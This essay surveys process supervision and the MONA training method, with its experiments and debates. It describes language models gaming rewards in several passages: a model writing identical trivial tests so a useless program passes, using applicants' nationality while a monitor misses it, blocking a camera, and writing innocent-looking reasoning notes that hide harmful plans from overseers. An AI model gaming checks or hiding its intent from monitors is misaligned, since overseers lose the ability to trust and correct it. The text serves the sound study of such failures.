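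The first of them, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples. It earned reward for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of that reasoning. During training, its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although neither habit was directly rewarded. DeepSeek's researchers had suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Their result is what one would expect from Sutton and Barto's maxim when the reward is right.

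The same researchers tried judges trained to score individual reasoning steps, but dropped them for three reasons. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define. Steps are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. They also write that a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes extra computing and complicates the whole process. They still found such judges good at ranking finished answers, and they caution that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

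Rewarding only answers also had a drawback, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in performance from this reward in exchange for reasoning that people could follow.

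### How models game a step judge

A step judge is a model trained on imperfect labels. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a language model trained against the judge's scores can exploit the judge's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better. The monitors that Wong and colleagues used against reward hacking in code were exploited in the same way.

Language models can hack step judges in crude ways. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained language models using only the scores of such judges. One judge had learned from labelled steps, and the model trained on its scores drifted into empty or nonsensical answers that the judge scored highly. A second judge had learned without step labels, and a model trained on its scores eventually wrote a single step and stopped. A third judge had learned from labels produced by the second, and the model trained on its scores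 put its whole solution into one long step, so the judge could only rate the full solution.

One difficulty is combining many step scores into one reward. If the reward is the product of the scores, as in Lightman and colleagues' selection method, ten steps that each score 0.95 give a reward of about 0.60, while a single such step gives 0.95, so the model does better by writing fewer steps. If the reward is the sum, the model does better by writing more steps, and twenty trivial steps can score higher than five useful ones. Averaging the scores also rewards padding, because easy steps dilute the effect of a bad one.

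These failures show what happens when a learned model replaces the human overseer, as it must if training involves millions of steps. Christiano's Arthur has the same weakness, since it favours any action that its predictor of Hugh overrates. The failures don't refute the case for human approval, because a human would presumably reject an empty answer at once.

Step judges are safer for checking finished work than for rewarding it, because the model isn't learning to satisfy them. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems where the judge was least confident, the final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The same judge might soon have become unreliable if it had been used as a reward.

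### Judging whole proofs

Rewarding final answers doesn't work for proving theorems when there is no numerical answer to check, as may be the case. Shao and colleagues add that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek, which had dropped step judges, therefore trained a model to judge written reasoning.

Its judge, called a verifier, reads a complete proof and gives it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earns $1 - |s' - s|$ for giving a score of $s'$ to a proof they scored $s$. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check that the reported flaws exist and justify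 the score. When they included its rating in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second judge also measured that quality.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. When its output has the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is a rating of how well its self-assessment holds up. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that also rates it 0 and correctly explains why gets a reward of 0.24, while a model that rates it perfect gets nothing. If the verifier gives the proof 0.5, an honest self-assessment gets up to 0.62 and a perfect self-rating gets at most 0.50.

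A flawed proof that fools the verifier can still earn the full score of 1. Shao and colleagues respond by improving the verifier along with the model that writes the proofs. They run many independent checks on each new proof, have the second judge confirm any reported flaws, and use the results as new training labels. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

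The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computing for search. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so the results don't depend on grades from the verifier that helped train the system.

This is better evidence that judging reasoning can increase capability than Lightman and colleagues' study, because here the model was trained on the judge's scores. The verifier also works without a known answer, which brings it closer to advance approval. But it scores whole proofs instead of single steps, and proofs are an unusually favourable case. A mathematician wants the valid argument itself, so if every line is valid, it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. In customer service, by contrast, every line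 of a plan can seem reasonable even if the plan would cut customers off.

More recently, *LeanPRM* (2026) returned to single steps by training a small judge to label each step of a proof written in ordinary language. It draws on Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. The judge's reward depends on both the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of incorrect steps it catches, so it can't do well by approving everything. Formal checking gives the labels a firmer basis than another model's assessment would.

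Long tasks for AI agents rarely offer anything comparable. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and judges have to estimate this from outcomes. Many step rewards for agents are therefore outcome rewards in the same sense as those in *Math-Shepherd*. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead uses ordinary software to test whether each component of a program accepts and returns the right kinds of data. Flattery can't influence this test, but the internet provider's new address check would pass it because it takes an address and returns a yes or a no, as specified.

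### Whether to reward what a model writes to itself

In 2023, OpenAI said that rewarding each reasoning step benefits safety because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues called the method "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning instead of using outcomes as a stand-in for good behaviour.

A language model's chain of thought is part of its work, like the lines of a proof, and also evidence of what the model is about to do and why. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may improve the work but make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network, particularly where a model might have an incentive to deceive.

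Suppose the internet provider's agent draws up 100 plans, 10 of them harmful, and its notes reveal the harm in 8 of those 10. Then 2 of the 92 plans with innocent-looking notes are harmful, or about 2%. The company now starts penalising notes that look bad. The overseer will see the notes improve if the agent gives up harmful plans, as intended, but also if it keeps making the same plans and writes notes that reveal the harm in only one of them. In the second case, 9 of the 99 plans with innocent-looking notes are harmful, or about 9%, which is barely better than the 10% the company would assume without reading any notes.

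OpenAI's later research treats written reasoning mainly as evidence. Its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The paper also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model takes more computing to run, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

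During some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, OpenAI accidentally let the language models that score transcripts grade the chain of thought too. OpenAI concluded that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. The result is reassuring about limited, accidental grading, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately rewarded good-looking reasoning throughout training.

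When training R1, DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on the final summary that users read, to avoid interfering with the model's reasoning, but it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. If the reasoning is supposed to serve as evidence, rewarding it for harmlessness is worse than rewarding it for helpfulness, because a monitor most needs to see dangerous intentions.

Leaving reasoning entirely unrewarded also risks making it hard to read and therefore hard to monitor. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek's language reward seems a fairly safe remedy because it depends on how many words are in the right language, not on what they reveal. Penalising a model for writing down a bad plan puts much more pressure on the content of its reasoning than this reward does.

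Advance approval makes it harder to avoid rewarding the agent's reasoning, because an overseer can judge a plan better after reading the agent's notes. The overseer might reject the new address check, for example, because the notes explain what it is for. But if the notes affect the rating, training also rewards the agent for writing notes that win approval. The company could instead have one overseer rate plans without seeing the notes, and another read the notes only to check whether training is going wrong. This would preserve more of the notes' value as evidence, but the overseer rating the plans would know less about those plans.

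## Training on the next step only, with approval that looks ahead

Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision avoids the problem of grading an agent's notes, because the overseer rates only the step that the agent proposes to take. Steven Byrnes reconstructs the procedure in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*:

1. The agent thinks about what to do next, for up to some maximum time, without contact with people or the live internet. It may read a saved copy of the internet.
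2. It proposes a single step in the outside world, such as sending a particular email to a particular address.
3. Most of the time, a person or a simple program carries out the step. Every so often, the developers halt the agent first and rate how reasonable the proposal looks, for example by comparing it with other proposals from the same agent.
4. They use the rating to adjust whatever the agent did since its previous step, and nothing earlier.

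The agent then goes back to thinking, and the loop repeats.

Under this procedure, no training signal passes back through events in the real world. Suppose the internet provider's agent emails an engineer about an undiagnosed fault, reads the reply and proposes restarting some routers at night. If the overseer likes the proposal, training reinforces the thinking that came after the engineer's reply, but not the email that prompted the reply. This is a loss, because the email was a good idea. But if the agent had written to the overseer to talk up its own judgment, training would not reinforce that message either, even if it made the overseer more lenient later.

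Karnofsky wants the loop to stop an agent from gradually learning to take money or influence it shouldn't have. Taking a little may help the agent do its task. If nobody notices, training on results reinforces the behaviour, and the agent becomes bolder and more skilled at it. Byrnes agrees that the loop would stop this, but it would still train the agent to make its proposals look better than they are. He expects the explanations in them to become manipulative, and even to include disinformation where the auditors can't check. Karnofsky replies that overselling the next step isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively accepts this.

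An agent that had fully absorbed this training would be much stranger than a lazy or short-sighted employee, who still cares about having to face the boss next week. Byrnes compares the agent to someone who sincerely believes, with each email they write, that the world will end before the email is sent and that the boss will then judge that one email.

### Immediate reward plus approval

In January 2025, Google DeepMind published a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Byrnes asked Farquhar and colleagues whether MONA was the idea he had described, and one of them confirmed it. Their paper added a formal statement of the method, an account of where the safety comes from, and experiments.

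Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent in state $s_i$ towards the action $a$ with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. Myopic training drops the later rewards. MONA drops them too, but adds an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary:} \quad \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right] \right)$$

$$\text{myopic:} \quad \arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

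$$\text{MONA:} \quad \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode, $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment, and $r^A$ is the advance approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A developer can also collect $r^I$ and $r^A$ as a single rating.

Under the myopic objective alone, the corridor robot never sets out for the shelf. The extra term changes this if an overseer rates each action by forecasting how a competent delivery would go from wherever the action leads. Rolling one position towards the shelf leaves seven actions to go, so the overseer rates it $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. Staying at the desk leaves eight, which gives a rating of about 0.48. The robot therefore rolls, and the same comparison favours every later action of the delivery. Its behaviour takes the future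 into account only because the overseer's ratings do.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the highest expected return obtainable after each action. This result is reassuring about capability, but optimal behaviour under a flawed reward includes exploiting the flaw. An overseer who could forecast that reward perfectly, and rated actions accordingly, would teach the agent to exploit it. The protection depends on overseers approving what seems useful to them rather than what they predict will earn a high reward.

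### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

A *multi-step reward hack* needs at least two steps, none of which earns the reward alone. The robot's trick with the photograph of a cup is one if the robot must first fetch the photograph from a drawer at the far end of the corridor, since fetching it earns nothing by itself. In ordinary training, the reward for fooling the camera also reinforces the trip to the drawer. Under MONA, the reward for the trip depends only on the overseer's judgment of it, and an overseer who wants a cup on the desk has no reason to approve of fetching a photograph.

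If the photograph is on the desk, the trick takes a single action and immediately earns a reward of 1. Setting out for the shelf earns only 0.53 in approval, so a MONA agent learns the trick unless the overseer penalizes the trick heavily. The method does nothing to prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy. Developers who have raters score each chatbot answer separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation, are already doing something close to MONA, and their chatbots still learn to flatter.

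Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress if only single-step reward hacking remains. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with sensors or confuse a judge. With a longer plan, an agent can use early steps to undermine the evaluation of later ones, or to reach situations that no human has experienced, where nobody knows what to expect. Designers can also limit the damage by choosing how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour. These expectations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

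### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the protection precise with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. They use a criterion from earlier work on such diagrams, which says that an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to every later reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. MONA counts an action's effects only up to its immediate result. By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the agent has an incentive to control this result, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. Later rewards still arrive, but training doesn't include them in what it maximises when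 it adjusts this action.

So the agent still has reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is proposing, but not to use that step to make the overseer easier to mislead later. The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval. If the overseer computes approval by playing out the consequences, the diagram needs that arrow.

The theorem is also about the incentives training creates, which don't fully determine how a trained agent behaves. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* objects that an agent needs expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve of, since the overseer's forecasts are related to what really happens. Training might therefore produce an agent that cares about some long-term results. Such an agent would normally earn the same approval as one that cares only about its next rating, so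 training would not correct it. The difference would appear only in an unfamiliar situation, when it may be too late to fix.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that something like this could happen if an agent reasons about its own goals and chooses a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. The reward doesn't encourage this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also think of it. They consider it a reasonable concern but not a likely outcome. The theorem can't settle the disagreement, and the agents in their experiments were too simple to provide much evidence.

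### Easy tests and a forbidden attribute

The experiments compare ordinary training with MONA in three settings. Both methods use the same rewards and differ only in whether a later reward counts towards an earlier step. So if the MONA agent behaves better, the reason can't be that it received better feedback.

In the first setting, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. In step one, the model wrote ten tests for a problem. A fixed copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. In step two, the model wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

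For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents got better at programming. By about step 500, the ordinary agent had found the hack. Given the problem of sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. That took eight more characters, which lowered the reward by 0.016, so the ordinary agent had a slight incentive not to sort the list. The ordinary agent later settled on an even simpler approach, writing ten identical tests and a program that always returned the same value.

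This fits the definition of a multi-step hack because the easy tests earned no more reward than good tests would have, and the useless program would have failed good tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA scored better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

The MONA agent's good tests are harder to explain, since its reward didn't depend on coverage either. Its tests included edge cases and multi-word inputs, where the ordinary agent used single words. Presumably the model learned to write such tests in its earlier training, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop. If the model had started out writing careless tests, it might have kept writing them.

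The setting also has a single-step hack, which the agent sometimes used: writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The penalty for program length removed the incentive to do this. If each of ten cases takes about 40 characters, the total penalty is 0.8, which is most of the reward for passing every test. The researchers therefore dealt with the single-step hack by adjusting the reward, as most developers would.

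The second setting was a set of invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. They built the data so that cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

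$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The MONA agent reached roughly this level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, which it could only do by using nationality. The monitor almost never flagged either agent. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. All five runs of each method showed this pattern.

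In a separate experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the results stayed much the same. The penalty therefore probably didn't teach the ordinary agent to avoid being flagged. But the experiment still shows that an agent can satisfy a reasonable monitor in its first step while using the forbidden information to earn reward in its second.

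In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected them to learn a hack in which they took turns winning at a token price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several forms of collusion but never settled on one, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with their training setup. The two successful experiments with language models used settings designed to make a particular hack easy to learn and see.

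### How far ahead training should look

A developer doesn't have to choose between a horizon of one step and the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts immediate rewards for $M$ steps and lets approval stand in for everything afterwards. If $M$ includes the current step, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \; + \; r^A(s_{i+M-1},\,a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

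With $M=1$ this is MONA, and when $M$ covers the whole episode, it amounts to ordinary training. A low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted, but it shrinks distant rewards gradually, so a large enough distant reward can still matter. A cutoff at $M$ steps removes all weight from rewards beyond it and can keep rewards within it at nearly full weight.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tests different horizons. An agent on a 4 by 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box entering. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

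Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps, whereas the route that blocks the camera gets its first box in at step 12 and its second at step 20. (These step counts are invented.) An agent that counts only the rewards within its horizon would compare the two routes like this:

| Horizon in steps | One box, camera clear | Block the camera, then both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
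| 15 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.80 |

With a horizon of 3, neither route gives any reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. With a horizon of 10 or 15, it takes the honest route. A horizon of 20 includes the rewards from both routes, and the agent blocks the camera because that gives a clearly larger reward.

Approval can supply the foresight that an agent with a short horizon lacks. The researchers simulated an overseer who wanted only one box in the hole and predicted how well the task would go after each action. Suppose a push towards the hole leaves 4 steps to go and has a forecast of 0.96, while a push towards the camera leaves 7 and has a forecast of 0.93. An agent with a horizon of one step then heads for the hole. In the experiment, MONA with accurate approval learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera.

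But noise can easily hide a gap of 0.03. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, presumably because a real reward of 1 outweighs a noisy forecast. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to hack. Agents with no approval hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, though they needed a longer horizon to do anything useful.

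The longest safe horizon depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the hack. A developer who hasn't discovered the hack won't know how many steps it takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent less effective, and it doesn't rule out every hack that is longer than the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent looking one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, the best possible, while an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would have this effect. Similarly, the first half of a long hack might happen to bring high short-term reward, and the agent would then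 be close enough for the rest to fall within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think that stumbling on such a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right, but this possibility prevents them from proving that a given horizon excludes a given class of hacks.

Perhaps the most informative result from this setting comes from an experiment in which the researchers started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many training steps as it takes to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack. Even an agent that already uses the hack every time will give it up, because the early steps of the hack no longer earn any reward.

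### The 2026 reproduction

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath returned to this setting using DeepMind's published code and data. With ordinary training, in 91.5% of cases the neural-network agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the task as intended. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Heath calculated these figures from the results that DeepMind had released, not from new runs, and they confirm what the original runs found. He did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table of values instead of a neural network.

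His contribution was to replace the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the original experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which no real developer would have. Heath trained two small classifiers on sampled behaviour, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended result and the other whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best version produced no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

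The runs were too short to show whether the realistic overseer caused this poor performance. The best one lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back. The pilot shows that it is possible to build and run such an overseer in this grid, but it provides little evidence about how safe or useful the overseer would be.

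### Choosing the size of a step

MONA depends on how a step is defined, because the agent can still optimise freely within one. Natural choices include one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be no larger than the largest unit an overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. These limits may still allow a weak agent a long stretch of work per step, but they admit that a strongly superhuman agent could be severely restricted, to a degree nobody yet knows.

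The internet provider's four plans show how much the length of a step matters. If a step ends when the agent picks a plan, only the overseer's estimate counts, and the agent sends out the booklet. If a step lasts a month, the complaint count becomes part of the immediate reward. The router restarts then score only one point higher than the broken complaints form, as before, so the agent would choose a slightly more effective way of blocking complaints if it had one. Both cases are MONA, but the longer step gives the agent nearly all the incentives of outcome training.

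In the forum discussion, one of Farquhar and colleagues suggested a compromise for an agent that uses a computer. The overseer could see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that loads after a click, but nothing later. This departs slightly from advance approval as defined here, but it should prevent many silly mistakes, and an agent has little room to scheme using a web page that has just loaded.

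### Objections from readers, and what happened next

The author made that suggestion in reply to a reader who feared that a computer-using agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The author expected the agent to be clumsy but not useless. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu while the agent is booking a restaurant table, the overseer can still see the history, and should next approve of going back and clicking on the booking link. This is a fair answer for a weak agent on a familiar task, but it is less reassuring when the overseer doesn't recognise a mistake.

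Another reader asked how MONA compares with letting the overseer choose the actions, if the overseer is an AI that can tell good actions from bad ones. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and an agent trained with MONA might only learn to copy the overseer's choices, or to produce impressive but pointless ones. The author replied that the true score rose during MONA training in both language-model settings, so the agent became better than the untrained model it started from. But he conceded that this argument doesn't quite work for the programming task, where the judge was not instructed to be a bad programmer. The loan task is better evidence of improvement, though part of the reward there came from checking decisions against the right answers, which an overseer acting alone would not have had.

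A third reader wanted tests on tasks that nobody had selected for being hackable, with performance close to that of ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected this to be easier by 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that others would continue. Heath studied how to build the overseer in a pilot, but used the same small grid.

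Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. One of them told a reader that hardly any serious reward hacking was happening then, let alone the multi-step kind, so developers would give up reward for little benefit. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, and wrote that developers should presume some important hacks will escape detection, especially once models seem able to copy themselves. Nobody has shown that ordinary training caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face or that MONA would have prevented it. But such an attack takes many steps, and it is now much harder to argue that multi-step hacks are too rare or harmless to justify giving up reward to prevent them.

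## Does approval bring outcome optimisation back in?

An overseer who approves of an act because it seems likely to turn out well is estimating its outcome. David Lindner told AXRP that the approval reward in MONA is "mostly about evaluating the long-term impact of an intermediate action". A critic could therefore argue that MONA still trains agents on outcomes, and does it badly, because the overseer has to guess the results instead of observing them.

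### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this case in 2020 in *Arguments against myopic training*, an essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite as questioning the value of short-sighted optimisation. His argument has four main premises:

1. An agent trained only on its next reward will do long tasks well only if that reward includes an estimate of how each act affects results many steps later.
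2. To earn high ratings under such estimates, an agent needs the same long-range planning as an agent trained on the results themselves.
3. A supervisor can judge acts much more easily after seeing their results than by predicting them.
4. If a supervisor predicts results well enough to train a competitive agent, the agent's plans can manipulate that supervisor too.

Ngo concludes that training on the next step costs a lot and brings no clear gain in safety.

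Premise 3 is the least controversial. When an agent sends an email, a supervisor who rates single steps has to decide at once whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give the email a 0, wait for the reply and reward whatever good comes of it. Ngo thinks that having to understand the advantages of each move beforehand would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He grants that nobody can wait for the results of a plan that takes decades, so any method needs some prediction there.

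Ngo supports premise 2 with some algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. Whatever the approvals are, full-horizon training favours the same actions if the reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The subtracted term is the highest approval available in the next state $s'$. The agent gets it back by taking the best action there, so its return from action $a$ is $M(s,a)$ if it acts optimally from then on.

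Suppose the internet provider's agent picks a plan in one step and carries it out in the next, with no discounting. The overseer gives the booklet a 7 at both steps and the new address check a 1 at both. Under the converted reward, picking the booklet earns $7 - 7 = 0$ and sending it earns 7. Picking the address check earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and installing it earns 1. This reward arrives at the end, as an outcome reward would, but the agent still sends the booklet. The calculation doesn't use the complaint count, under which the address check would score 12.

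The algebra shows that anyone can rewrite approval as a reward for a full-horizon agent, but not that approval is equivalent to the outcome reward the designers would otherwise have used. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the same formula works if the approvals are random numbers, so it is a poor guide to what an agent learns from approval. The converted reward also generally depends on which action the agent took, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the action's results.

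Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended myopic training in the same comments. He agreed that prediction is a serious handicap wherever people could reward results correctly, and that an agent trained one step at a time may well think far ahead. But he argued that small errors in an outcome reward can encourage catastrophe, whereas small errors in approval rarely do. Ngo replied that one small flaw in how a supervisor forms judgments can distort many of them.

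### Foreseen results and measured results

The objection is partly right, because approval does train the agent to produce good results, as far as the overseer can foresee them. The two kinds of training differ only where results and forecasts disagree. Among the provider's four plans, the router restarts and the address check both cut the complaint count far more than the overseer expects. Outcome reward credits the agent for these extra reductions and approval doesn't, because only a reward based on measured results can reinforce means that work for reasons the overseer missed.

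Ngo tested this defence by imagining a supervisor who approves of actions to the extent that they seem likely to lead to more berries. If gaining power would help the agent collect berries, and the supervisor knows this, approval will teach the agent to gain power. Shah answered that the supervisor would see the agent trying to take over the world and would disapprove. Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices this could just as well penalise it in ordinary training.

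Ngo is right about the cases the supervisor notices. In the cases the supervisor misses, ordinary training fully rewards any trick that brings berries, while approval rewards a trick only if the supervisor can see that it will work. This protection fails when an overseer sees an act's benefit but not its harm, so better foresight makes approval safer only if the overseer learns about the harms as well as the benefits. For example, if an engineer tells the provider's overseer that the new address check will cut complaints by a third, without explaining how, the overseer's estimate will rise and approval will favour the broken form.

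Premise 4 depends on a more elaborate example. An agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. It plans a bestseller whose later paragraphs together form pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph is a promising start, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book and is influenced by the propaganda in that prediction. The supervisor then rates the first paragraph a little higher, and training reinforces the planning that produced it.

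A supervisor could avoid this by predicting the book only roughly. Ngo replies that a rough prediction isn't enough to train a capable agent. If the agent is building a rocket, the supervisor has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need in order to reward the agent for making them. Predictions that detailed would probably reproduce the propaganda as well.

The example is a strong objection to overseers who reproduce the agent's future output to judge it. It is weaker against an overseer who approves of a part because an engineer's drawing calls for it, since that overseer doesn't need to know what the agent will later write or say. Ngo allows that manipulative plans might depend on finer details than honest ones, but he doubts it, because engineering usually depends on details more than persuasion does. Neither he nor Shah had evidence on this.

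Shah also suggested an easier procedure, in which the supervisor rates each action separately after seeing the consequences of the whole episode. Ngo replied that this gives up the safety benefit. If the first ten actions trick the supervisor into thinking that the eleventh state is wonderful, the supervisor will approve of all ten, just as ordinary training would reward them. The MONA paper, which Shah co-wrote, later excluded this procedure by requiring that approval not depend on observed consequences. This concedes Ngo's point about safety, but it also strengthens his objection about how much work supervision takes, because it rules out the easier procedure.

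### Six ways of building approval

Approval can depend on measured outcomes to very different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Question behind the rating | Where measured outcomes enter |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Would this act help me finish the task? | Nowhere |
| The overseer's forecast for the agent | Would it help the agent finish the task? | Nowhere |
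| A stronger predictor | What does a prediction market or research team expect? | Indirectly, if the predictors forecast the measured reward |
| The overseer carrying on | What did I score when I finished the task from here? | Through the overseer's score |
| An AI carrying on in a simulator | What did the agent score from here? | Through the simulated score |
| The real episode | What did the agent really score? | Directly |

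An overseer who asks "would this help me?" won't approve of anything that only a more skilled worker could use. If the provider's agent requests five years of raw fault logs, such an overseer will give the request a low rating if they couldn't analyse the logs themselves. An overseer who instead forecasts what the agent could do with the logs may rate the request highly, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have made or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect such forecasts to be the right choice in many cases, and they used them in their main experiments with language models.

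Overseers can also put far more effort into a forecast than would be practical if the agent had to wait for it before acting. They could commission a research project on a single proposed action, because training can use the result whenever it arrives. They could also let the agent explain its proposal before they rate it, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

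An overseer who relies on a prediction market brings measured outcomes back in, because the market's prices forecast those measurements. In the loan task, where the agent has to leave an applicant's nationality out of a summary, traders might spot a hidden reference to nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve of the summary. At the internet provider, if traders understood both plans, a market that paid out on next month's complaints would price the address check at 12 and the router restarts at 10, which is the same ranking the complaint count gives. This problem is hard to avoid because a market has to pay out on something people can measure. A research team is safer if the overseer asks it how customers will fare instead of how many will complain.

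If the overseer finishes the task personally and uses the resulting score, approval won't reward hacks the overseer would almost never complete, but it can reward hacks the overseer would complete without noticing. For example, the agent could draft the new address check and leave a note listing the last two settings to change. A helpful overseer would then install the check and see complaints fall.

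Letting an AI finish the task in a perfect simulator gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect simulator protects against tricks that use something it leaves out, so a simulation without a complaints form could not teach the agent to break the form. Replaying the real episode and adding up its rewards gives no protection, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training. The objection that approval brings outcome optimisation back in is therefore completely correct for both simulation and replay.

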